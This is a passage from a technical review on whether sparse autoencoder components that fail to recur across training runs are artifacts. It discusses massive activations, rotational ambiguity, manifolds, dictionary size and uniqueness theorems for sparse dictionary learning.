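Stable and unstable components also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the components, and kept the descriptions that predicted a component's activity reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable components and 11.3 percent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32.0 percent of the stable ones. Typical unstable components responded to words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran", and others responded to punctuation or capital letters. Typical stable components responded to reflexive pronouns, or to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

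The difference is clear enough for a language model to detect. The researchers showed GPT-5 100 descriptions labelled 0 or 1, without saying what the labels meant, and asked it to label 100 more. It was right 88 percent of the time.

Some of these descriptions are what one would expect if the components were artifacts. One unstable component supposedly responds to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", which sounds like a describer searching for a pattern in an arbitrary collection. A component for words starting with "Tro" is less suspicious. Many of GPT-2's tokens are fragments of words, and predicting the rest of a word requires information about the fragment that came before. Such components may not interest people who study concepts, but that isn't evidence that they are artifacts of the training run.

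Lim and colleagues used six statistics of a single run's dictionary to predict which components would recur in other dictionaries. Given one stable and one unstable component, their prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a prediction based only on how often each component was active. One of the statistics, how close a component is to its neighbours in the dictionary, reached at least 81 percent alone. Components therefore differ systematically in how likely they are to recur. This fits the view that the unstable ones are junk as well as it fits the view that they are real factors of a kind that is hard for SAEs to learn.

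### Components with a large effect that do not recur

In several language models, the components that matter most to the network recur less often than components chosen at random, the opposite of what we would expect if unstable components were artifacts with little effect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and ranked the components by how much the network's predictions worsened when each one was set to zero. In five of the models, on average between 43 and 48 of the top 50 components had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 components chosen at random.

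The cause is massive activations in language models. A few tokens, often the first in a text, produce enormous values in a few coordinates, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9 percent of the variation in a layer. Every SAE has to reconstruct this direction, and a TopK SAE can do so in many ways.

Suppose the activation is (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. One component with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 rebuilds it exactly. Two components with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of about 8.3, also rebuild it exactly because their second coordinates cancel. If a TopK SAE has components to spare, both solutions are equally good, since it has no penalty on strengths. In a real layer, the second coordinate could be any of hundreds of directions at right angles to the first. If two runs used unrelated second directions, the cosine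 between their components would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the matching threshold.

The example also shows why these components seem so important. Deleting the second one leaves (5, 6.7), which has a large error in a coordinate that should be zero. In four of the networks, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top component that lay outside the dominant direction. This did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as deleting the whole component. The components therefore seemed important mostly because deleting them upset a cancellation.

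Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training raised the share of the top 50 components that recurred from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Penalising the strengths also raised recurrence. In the example, the single component has a total strength of 10 and the pair has 16.7, so a penalty favours the single component. Adding this penalty to the TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction. ReLU SAEs already have the penalty, and at least 95 percent of their top 50 recurred in each of the eight models compared.

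The non-recurring components were also little use for controlling a network. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by altering five components chosen from the top 50. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the components partly aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent of cases, respectively.

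This result supports part of the artifact argument. A run's random choices determine how its components divide the dominant direction, and no single component in such a group represents anything by itself. But the direction they reconstruct together is certainly in the activations. In the five models where an SAE had a component almost exactly along that direction, the component recurred in every run.

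Delisle and Tan's result is compatible with the deletion experiment, because Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random samples of unstable components, while the reversal affects a small group at the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak tendency for more important components to recur, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. But their result does mean that the size of a component's effect can't show whether a component that fails to recur is real.

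### When a matched component has a different effect

The artifact argument also depends on what counts as recurring. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares components by the effect of deleting them. Li trained five SAEs for each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. After pairing components one-to-one by direction, Li deleted a component from one SAE's representation of the image, measured the change in the model's output, and did the same with its partner. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

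Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the combination. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners, so agreement in effect is evidence that two runs have found the same thing. It is also a demanding standard, since the cosine rule that best fitted Li's development data required a cosine of 0.96 between the decoder directions and 0.71 between the encoder directions. On new data, that rule predicted at least 96.6 percent of outcomes correctly.

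If every component that fails to recur is an artifact, then by Li's standard 30 to 88 percent of the sampled pairings would be evidence that their components are artifacts. Under a looser standard, some of those components would no longer be classified as artifacts, even though the activations would be the same.

### Agreement and truth in synthetic data

Synthetic data let researchers check directly whether disagreement between runs indicates error. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from known directions. They varied the number of directions from 3,072 to 12,288 and also varied how unequal the directions' frequencies were, which gave 16 settings. In each setting they trained each of seven methods three times and measured how well the runs agreed with each other and with the ground truth.

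Across all methods and settings, the correlation between agreement between runs and recovery was 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the strengths. When all directions were equally frequent, the TopK SAE's average cosine with the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 directions to 0.18, which is close to chance, with 12,288. Low agreement between runs is therefore a sign that a dictionary as a whole may be wrong.

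However, each point in these correlations is the average for one method in one setting, and Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery. Even when the averages correlate strongly, many of the unmatched components can be real. Suppose there are 100 true factors, and each run finds a random 80 of them and fills its other 20 places with artifacts that never recur. Two runs will then share 64 components on average, because the second run finds 80 percent of the first run's 80. Of the first run's 36 unmatched components, 20 are artifacts and 16 are true factors that the second run missed.

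More generally, if each run recovers a share r of the factors, two runs agree on r², and the real share of the unmatched components is

r(1 − r) / (1 − r²) = r / (1 + r)

Agreement and recovery rise together here, much as they did for Choi and colleagues. But as the method improves, the share of unmatched components that are real also rises, from 44 percent at r = 0.8 to 49 percent at r = 0.95. A better method produces fewer artifacts, so components that narrowly miss a match make up more of the unmatched set.

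More runs would solve the problem if every factor were equally easy to find. With r at 0.8 and four other runs for comparison, fewer than 1 in 100 of the components that never recur would be real. But if some factors are much harder to find, as rare concepts are, they will make up most of the real components that remain unmatched, and each additional run will match few of them.

Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 components on data with 80 true factors. The SAE recovered the factors well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the factors and their matches, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. They explain that with so much spare capacity, several components can match one factor well, and different runs settle on different but valid ones.

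The scores don't prove that the extra components were valid. Recovery counts one component for each of the 80 factors, while agreement averages over all 160. If the 80 matched components agreed across runs at about 0.95, the other 80 would need to average only about 0.59 to produce the overall score. Those other components could be rough copies of true factors or something worse.

### Consistency as a requirement

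Song and colleagues argue, largely on practical grounds, that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential criterion for judging SAEs. If a new run produces a new dictionary, other researchers can't reproduce findings about particular components, and someone has to interpret the new dictionary from scratch. Consistency matters even more when the training data are private, because outsiders can't check a component against the data. Many uses of SAEs, such as steering a model or removing a bias, already assume that the component is stable.

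One objection is that consistency across training runs is unattainable and that components are only a useful way of dividing up the activations, which is close to what Paulo and Belrose conclude. Song and colleagues reply that their TopK SAE reached an average agreement of 0.80 between runs, and that a useful division is more useful if it is stable. Other objections are that interpretations can be good enough without consistency, and that insisting on it could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability.

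A third objection is that researchers should focus on circuits, the larger mechanisms that components form together. The reply is that a circuit is hard to verify if its components change with every run. Finally, some expect the field to develop more consistent methods without a formal standard. Song and colleagues think that would take longer, partly because many papers don't report how unstable their components are.

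These are good reasons to prefer a method whose runs agree, other things being equal. A researcher who wants to build on a component also has reason to choose one that others can find again. These reasons hold even if the components that don't recur aren't artifacts. Song and colleagues' standard, like Conjecture's, applies to methods, and the evidence that agreement indicates correctness is strongest for methods. The correlations don't support rejecting a particular component because one other run lacks it.

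### Clear descriptions without a counterpart

Unmatched components with an obvious meaning are the hardest cases for the artifact argument. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe every component in two runs, then scored each description by how well it predicted whether the component was active, using 100 passages where it was and 100 where it wasn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.80.

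The component for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, although its cosine with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A component for definite articles and similar words in legal documents scored 0.91. Its partner, with a cosine of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short linking words and scored 0.46. A third component, for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, scored 0.85, and its partner was a poorly described component for punctuation marks.

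Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because the description was good in one run and bad in the other, so they aren't typical. Most unmatched components had low or middling scores, and components found in more runs had better descriptions on average. This is some evidence that the unmatched group contains more artifacts. Still, a significant fraction of components found in only one run had high scores.

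A defender of the artifact argument could cite Heap and colleagues, who got good scores for SAEs trained on random networks. Their result is a fair objection to treating a clear description as proof that the network has learned a concept. But an SAE's encoder receives only the activation, so it can't single out country names in court citations unless the activations for those words differ from the others. This would hold in a random network too, because its activations still depend on the words in the input. The component therefore corresponds to something in the activations, which should not be true of an artifact of the run.

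It doesn't follow that the component is a true factor. All three examples involve legal text, and the second run had to rebuild the activations for the same text without those components, so it may have divided the material among different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale. The unstable components of different runs lie in largely the same region of the space, even though few of them match individually.

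## How one activation space can have many equally good sparse descriptions

Two runs of an SAE can disagree even if both describe the activations correctly. A surveyor can give the same position as distances north and east or as distances north-east and south-east, and both descriptions are correct. If SAE runs differ in this way, a component that fails to recur still describes something in the activations, so it is not an artifact of the run. But there is no reason to call it a true factor, since other directions would have described the same thing just as well.

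### A circle with no preferred direction

Suppose the activations are points spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has m components but may use only one for each point. Its best strategy is to space the directions equally and describe each point by the nearest one. If the point lies at an angle δ from that direction, the best strength is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. Averaged over the circle, the explained variance is

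1/2 + (m / 4π) sin(2π / m)

This comes to about 71 percent for three directions and 95 percent for eight. A TopK SAE can reach these values by using the same directions in its encoder and keeping the largest strength.

Rotating the whole dictionary by any angle doesn't change the formula's value, because the error, the number of active components and the average strength all stay the same. Random starting weights are also equally likely to point in any direction, so each run ends at a random rotation.

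Whether a component recurs then depends only on m and the matching threshold. Three directions are 120° apart, so a rotation of 60° puts each new direction halfway between two old ones, with a cosine of 0.5 to each. None of them match at a threshold of 0.7, but all three match if the rotation is less than about 46°. With eight directions, each is within 22.5° of one in the other run, so the cosine is at least 0.92 and all eight recur every time.

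| Directions | Explained variance | Lowest possible best match | Reappearance rate at 0.7 | Reappearance rate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 0.50 | 76% | 30% |
| 4 | 82% | 0.71 | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 95% | 0.92 | 100% | 81% |
| 24 | 99% | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

When a layer holds one circle, a researcher who sees eight components recur in every run might mistake them for eight concepts. Comparing the matches with chance wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a 768-dimensional layer, a cosine of 0.92 is far above what random directions would produce. That match is evidence for the plane containing the circle, because both runs put their directions in the same two dimensions out of 768, but it isn't evidence for any of the eight directions.

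SAEs do behave like this when trained on a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 components and found that the components spread out around the circle, each active on its own arc. Adding components kept lowering the loss until there were dozens. When the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing up the circle and extra components soon brought little benefit. Circles are therefore less likely to use up most of a dictionary, which was Michaud and colleagues' main worry. But the ambiguity remains, because a ring with varying distances also looks the same after any rotation.

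Different rotations of the directions work equally well only if the points are spread evenly around the circle. If the points sit in seven equally spaced clumps, as the days of the week might, seven directions aimed at the clumps explain all the variance, while the same directions rotated by half a step explain 81 percent. Training would then tend to favor one rotation, and recurrence would be evidence for the seven directions. Experiments are needed to determine how often real layers are closer to the even circle than to the clumps.

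### Mixing within a subspace

The plane of the circle is an example of a subspace, the set of points reachable by mixing a few directions in any amounts. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a subspace shared by the unstable components of their 96 GPT-2 runs. They computed the components' effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the directions substantially use. The unstable components used about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while equally large samples of stable components used about 620.

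Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the main axes of one run's unstable components described the unstable components of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own axes did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable components by their direction in one run worked about equally well in others. They conclude that the seed mainly affects how a run mixes directions within a region that all the runs share.

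The shared region is large, though. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59 percent of the squared length of any set of directions, so some overlap is guaranteed. The experiment does show that unstable components aren't just random directions, because random directions would not favour the same region in every run.

To test whether mixing could produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 true factors in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the factors pointed in varied directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight factors. Nearly every run recovered the 80 factors accurately, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

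Rotation within the plane can't fully explain such a low rate. If a run had 20 components pointing in random directions within a plane, a component from another run in the same plane would match at least one of them at 0.7 about 99.7 percent of the time, for the same reason that eight directions on a circle always recur. Most of the learned components must therefore point partly out of the plane. The runs overlap in this part of the space more than they would by chance, but they don't all recover the plane exactly.

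The learned components also described the data less well than the true factors did. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable component was active, subtracted what the stable components explained, and sorted the remainders into groups. The centres of these groups were much closer to the 20 true factors than the SAE's own components were, so the data contained enough information to identify the right directions. However, when the researchers put the centres into the decoder and retrained the encoder, explained variance didn't improve, perhaps because the encoder was too simple to use them.

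Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic model as evidence that this mechanism can cause instability, but they say it doesn't prove that every unstable component in a real network arises this way.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts have values that change gradually, such as temperature, or that run in a cycle, such as the days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B texts that differed mainly in one such value and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, known as manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average towards the Thursday average, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the position on the curve affects what the model does.

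An SAE can describe a manifold in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues use the term capture for when a small fixed group of components spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and their strengths vary from point to point. In shattering, each component covers its own stretch of the manifold, as on the circle. In dilution, many overlapping components cover the manifold redundantly. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 48 known shapes, the number of components allowed to be active determined which occurred. Capture was best with about four active components.

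The SAEs showed dilution on Llama's activations. As components were added one at a time to the group used to reconstruct each manifold, the reconstruction kept improving well after the group had more components than the number of dimensions the manifold needed. This pattern appeared in the average over five types of SAE.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the difference between runs, since different starting weights could lead to different but equally valid ways of covering the same manifold. Their results for calendar years show that the way a manifold is covered isn't always arbitrary. Most of the SAEs had some components that responded to the last digit of the year, and so switched on every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Decimal notation provides natural places to divide the years. Temperature and colour have fewer, so we'd expect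 their components to vary more between runs. One could test the suggestion by retraining an SAE several times and checking whether the components that change are the ones that cover manifolds.

### More components than factors

Spare components give a run more ways to describe a factor, which lowered agreement in the synthetic test where Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many components as there were true factors. Agreement also falls when a run has too few components to represent most factors. With 80 components for 800 factors, they found a recovery of 0.75 and an agreement of 0.60. These different causes call for opposite conclusions about a component that fails to recur. Researchers can tell them apart in synthetic data by measuring recovery, but in a real network they can measure only agreement. Both can occur in the same dictionary, since Song and colleagues found that SAEs give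 common groups of factors a disproportionate share of the components.

Spare components can also raise agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues' method ConSDL, which searches for the best component strengths for each activation instead of using an encoder, penalizes components that are similar and active together. Without this penalty, a dictionary of 12,288 components for the image model CLIP contained 5,564 near-duplicates, and the average cosine between matched components from different runs was 0.85. With the penalty, there was about one duplicate and the average cosine was 0.78. If a direction is easy to find again, so are its copies, so a run that wastes its spare components on copies can look more reproducible than one that uses them to make finer distinctions.

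### The size of the dictionary

Reruns normally keep the dictionary size fixed, but the choice of size affects which concepts appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 components. Its first technique, stitching, adds a component from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures whether the reconstruction improves.

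Components that had a cosine below 0.7 with everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. More similar components tended to make it worse, because the stitched SAE then represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 components in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest components in the smallest SAE had a cosine of about 0.3 with it. When this component was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.589 higher than at other times, while the larger SAE's error was 0.293 higher. The smallest SAE had mostly left the phrase out rather than describing it equally well in another way.

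Larger dictionaries also recombine the components of smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six components can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine components can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the pair has a total strength of 2, while the single combined component has a strength of 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations once the SAE has enough components to represent them all. A component for "blue" could recur in every six-component run but appear in no nine-component run on the same network.

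To find out whether real components are such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 components and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a component for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right component out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the components of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

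The parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the large SAE's directions, so the large SAE is not merely a recombination of a smaller one. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that components become more basic as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that best suits their task.

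The effect of dictionary size also depends on the method. In CLIP, Choi and colleagues found that a golden retriever component in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six components in a dictionary four times as large, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. The ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever component at both sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. A component can therefore persist across dictionary sizes because of the method, even when another method finds finer structure in the same activations.

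### Equally good in what respect

Paulo and Belrose take the pragmatic view that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing activation space, which allows each category to be divided further. On this view, whether a network contains "blue" and "square" or "blue square" may depend only on what someone wants to do with the components.

Disagreement between dictionaries isn't enough to establish this pragmatic view, because a correct dictionary would also disagree with a faulty one. The view also needs evidence that the dictionaries are equally good, and that evidence differs for reconstruction, sparsity and usefulness.

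The best-supported claim is that different sparse descriptions can reconstruct the activations equally well. Three ConSDL runs on Pythia-160M each explained 93 percent of the variance, with no difference at two decimal places, although the average cosine between their matched components was 0.81. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, argues more generally that infinitely many dictionaries can meet the same goals for reconstruction and sparsity, and gives this as its reason for measuring consistency. It interprets a mean cosine of about 0.35 between runs as a sign of equally valid decompositions. A low cosine can't show that by itself, since bad dictionaries also have low cosines with each other. The match between the ConSDL runs at two decimal places is also not very precise, since missing a rare concept barely changes the average error.

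Even a fixed dictionary can allow several descriptions of the same activation, as it did for (3, 4) in the first section. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, any encoder that uses every component has an equally accurate alternative that activates different components on some inputs. The proof does not establish whether trained SAEs have such dictionaries.

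Equal sparsity means little for TopK SAEs because the researcher fixes the number of active components in advance, and two runs can still activate different ones. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 40 active components and matched the dictionaries one-to-one. Matched components had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets active on the same input overlapped by only 40 percent (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). This means the sets shared about 23 of their 40 components. A component can therefore closely match the direction of a component in another run but be active on different inputs.

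The evidence on usefulness is mixed. Choi and colleagues tested how well the single best component, or the best five, could separate categories in six image datasets and 113 language tasks. For each method, the standard deviation of scores across three runs was at most 0.02, so runs with different components were about equally useful on average. But the test picks the best components separately for each dictionary, so it shows only that each run has something suitable for most of these tasks. Paulo and Belrose found a component for abbreviated country names in one run but not in another, and someone studying legal citations would still have been better off with the first.

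Usefulness for reading concepts may also differ from usefulness for changing a model's behaviour. Nelson and colleagues compared four types of SAE on Pythia-160M. The SAEs identified known concepts with almost the same accuracy, between 0.906 and 0.909, but their scores ranged from 0.293 to 0.381 on a test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier by switching components off. This was a comparison of methods, but it suggests that SAEs with equal scores for identifying concepts can't be assumed to score equally for changing behaviour.

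### Whether the runs are stuck in worse solutions

Someone who believes there is a single correct dictionary can accept that runs disagree but deny that their dictionaries are equally good. Some of the loss's many local minima may be lower than others. Each run might be stuck in a poor one, while the lowest is unique and would recur across runs if training could reach it.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to have poor local minima. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, there are many dictionaries whose components mix unrelated factors and whose loss can't be lowered by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. Training changes both at once, so it might still lower the loss, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training ends at such a point. *Sparse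 Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that the SAE loss probably has more poor local minima than the loss of its proposed alternative, and proves that the difference is large in a simplified case.

Experiments on synthetic data show that SAEs can get stuck in poor solutions. In the hardest equal-frequency setting of Choi and colleagues, with 12,288 true factors, the TopK SAE explained 40 percent of the variance, while the true dictionary would have explained all of it because the data contained no noise. Replacing the encoder's strengths with better ones raised the figure only to 42 percent, so the dictionary itself was bad. The differing runs here were wrong, since a better method, ConSDL, recovered the factors almost perfectly in this setting and in the other 15.

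A run can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes SAEs whose reconstruction error dropped within a few thousand training steps, though their directions were widely spread and didn't match the true dictionary. The sparsity penalty then turned the directions towards the dictionary slowly and incompletely. If unfinished runs like these had equal reconstruction error, they would look like equally valid alternatives.

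On real activations, the evidence for this reply is weaker. Across four image and language models, ConSDL reached an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, 17.6 percent higher than the average for six types of SAE. The average correlation between the strengths of matched components was 0.78, an improvement of 35.9 percent. But ConSDL reconstructed the activations only about as well as the other methods did. The higher agreement between runs could mean that ConSDL avoided poor solutions that reconstruction error can't detect, or that its additional rules led every run to the same one of several equally good descriptions.

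Nelson and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the SAE in steps and recording both error and agreement. AbsTopK is a TopK SAE that allows negative strengths. Their iSAE adds a penalty that keeps components used together from becoming too similar, and iSAE-ME also has a more powerful encoder that works in five steps.

| SAE type | Error, Pythia-160M | Average cosine between runs, Pythia-160M | Error, DINOv2 | Average cosine between runs, DINOv2 |
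|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.836 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.862 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.807 |

In both the language model and the image model, the type with the lowest error also had the lowest agreement. If poor solutions were the main cause of disagreement, we'd expect it to have the highest. Nelson and colleagues did find that pattern on their simpler synthetic data, where iSAE-ME reached an error of 0.001 and an average cosine of 0.999.

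Nelson and colleagues think the difficulty of training iSAE-ME holds it back on real activations. If so, better training might still bring agreement between runs. Another possible explanation is that its more powerful encoder can use a wider range of dictionaries equally well. The results don't decide between these explanations. They do show that synthetic data with one true dictionary are a poor guide to real networks, because lower error brought agreement in the synthetic data but not in the real networks. Whether a real layer has a single best sparse description depends on conditions such as how many components are active at once and how distinct their directions are.

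### Which unit has to recur

If training runs can produce different directions for the same structure, the result of a recurrence test depends on whether we test the individual directions or the structure they describe. With three directions on the circle, each direction reappears 76 percent of the time, but the plane always reappears. Similarly, almost none of the unstable components in GPT-2 recur, but the region they occupy does.

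Matching single components can also give inconsistent results. In CLIP, Choi and colleagues found a ReLU component that responded to beer bottles and related objects, and five ConSDL components that each had a cosine above 0.7 with it. These five responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, and their cosines with each other were only about 0.5. By the usual threshold, all five match the ReLU component, but no two of them match each other. It would be more accurate to say that a family of components recurred.

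To compare families, Choi and colleagues grouped the components of each CLIP run by direction and matched the centres of the groups. They scaled the agreement so that 1 is the agreement between repeated groupings of a single dictionary. The broad layout of the ConSDL dictionary was more reproducible than its details. ConSDL scored 1 with groups of about 192 components, 0.96 with 48, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with 3.

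Grouping by direction doesn't work for every family, however, because components that together span a manifold can be nearly at right angles, as can components that cover distant parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to group nine components belonging to colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to sort them into the right three groups, but measures of which components tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, succeeded. The test was small, but it suggests that recurrence tests for curved concepts should compare patterns of activity across a whole group.

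In their 2026 ICML abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across runs as a practical filter for whether components are faithful to the network. Applied to single directions, this filter would remove many components that describe part of a shared subspace, and it would keep all eight directions on the circle. It would treat both cases correctly if it were applied to subspaces or families, but larger units are also easier to match by chance. The whole activation space, for example, recurs in every run, whatever the SAE has learned. So a recurring group is informative only if it agrees across runs better than random groups of the same size drawn from the same dictionaries.

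## When only one sparse description fits, and why rare concepts still go missing

When data is spread evenly around a circle, every rotation of a dictionary fits equally well. For some other kinds of data, mathematicians have proved that only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its components. If a language model's activations were of this second kind, two perfect runs would return the same components, and any disagreement between real runs would mean that at least one was imperfect.

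### The spark condition

Suppose we already know the dictionary D, and every activation uses at most k of its components. We can work out which ones only if no other choice of k or fewer components gives the same activation. This requirement is the spark condition:

if D f = D f′, and f and f′ each have at most k nonzero strengths, then f = f′

The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meet the condition for k = 1, because no two of them lie on one line. They fail it for k = 2, because 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) both give (3, 4). In general, a dictionary meets the condition exactly when, in every set of 2k directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. In d dimensions, a set with this property can contain at most d directions, so k can be at most d/2. Random directions almost always meet the condition up to that limit.

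Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of their 100 synthetic factors in one plane and added up eight factors at a time. This broke the condition, because any direction in a plane is a mixture of two others. There is therefore no mathematical reason to expect runs to agree on those 20 factors.

### When the directions are unknown too

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the spark condition also makes the dictionary unique, provided the data contain enough examples of every combination. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most k active components can differ only in the order and scale of its components.

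The proof is easy for k = 1, where each activation is a multiple of a single direction. A rival dictionary must have a component along the line of each true direction. Two true directions can't share a component, because they lie on different lines. So the rival needs one component for each true direction, and since the two dictionaries are the same size, it has none left over.

For k = 2, the activations that combine directions a and b lie in a plane. With enough of these activations, the rival must have two components that span the same plane. The same holds for the plane of a and c. These two planes meet in the line through a. By comparing all the planes at once, Hillar and Sommer show that the rival must have a component on that line.

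The argument works only if a appears with different concepts in different examples. If a and b always appear together, the data determine the plane they span but not their directions within it, as on the circle.

Because of this need for variety, the theorem requires many activations. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k components out of m. For a given dictionary, k + 1 random activations from each combination are enough, or (k + 1) × C(m, k) in total. A fixed set of activations that works for every dictionary meeting the spark condition must be larger, and Hillar and Sommer's construction uses k × C(m, k)².

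The small synthetic test by Song and colleagues easily meets these requirements. Choosing 3 of 16 directions gives 560 combinations, so 2,240 activations would be enough, and they used 50,000. Six random directions in 8 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so the spark condition holds too. The theorem therefore applies, and the TopK SAE's recovery score of 0.97 is consistent with it. But the ReLU SAE scored only 0.63 on the same kind of data, so training can miss the answer even when it is unique. Hillar and Sommer leave the question of convergence open.

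Real dictionaries are far outside this range. The TopK SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens had 16,384 components with 64 active, which allows about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Hillar and Sommer give counts that are sufficient but not necessary, and they cite experiments that succeeded with less data. The minimum amount needed is an open problem.

Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE nevertheless pushes it towards the conditions of the theorem. TopK enforces the limit on active components exactly, and training lowers the reconstruction error. Training also encourages what they call the round-trip property, which means that the encoder returns f when given the activation D f. If this holds for every f with at most k nonzero strengths, the spark condition follows, because whenever two such vectors f and f′ produce the same activation, the encoder must return the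 same strengths for both, so f and f′ are equal.

All of this assumes perfect reconstruction, whereas that TopK SAE on GPT-2 explained 89 percent of the variance. Nelson and colleagues proved an approximate version that allows for error and considers only the combinations that occur in the data. Two SAEs must nearly agree, in both directions and strengths, if four conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct the activations with little error.
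- Components that occur on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, point in clearly different directions.
- Each component appears in varied company, and no two always appear together.
- Strengths vary enough within each combination.

The disagreement goes to zero as the error does. This is more realistic, but a network whose concepts lie on smooth curves could still fail the second condition, because neighbouring components on a curve point in similar directions.

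### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that true factors exist, which they call atomic features, and ask what we should then observe. They postulate that every activation is an exact sum of at most K factors from a fixed list of M, with strengths that are zero or positive. They also require that no mixture of 2K or fewer factors nearly cancels out. This is a stronger form of the spark condition, which only rules out exact cancellation.

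Their first theorem compares the true dictionary with any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly. The other dictionary can't do this with fewer than K active components, however large it is. If it has fewer than M components in total, it needs at least 2K of them for some activations. In Peng and colleagues' analogy, if a language can describe every situation in K words, a language whose vocabulary is even one word smaller must sometimes use twice as many.

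In the small (3, 4) example, suppose the three directions are the true factors and one is active at a time. A dictionary without the diagonal has only two components, but it needs both to build (3, 4).

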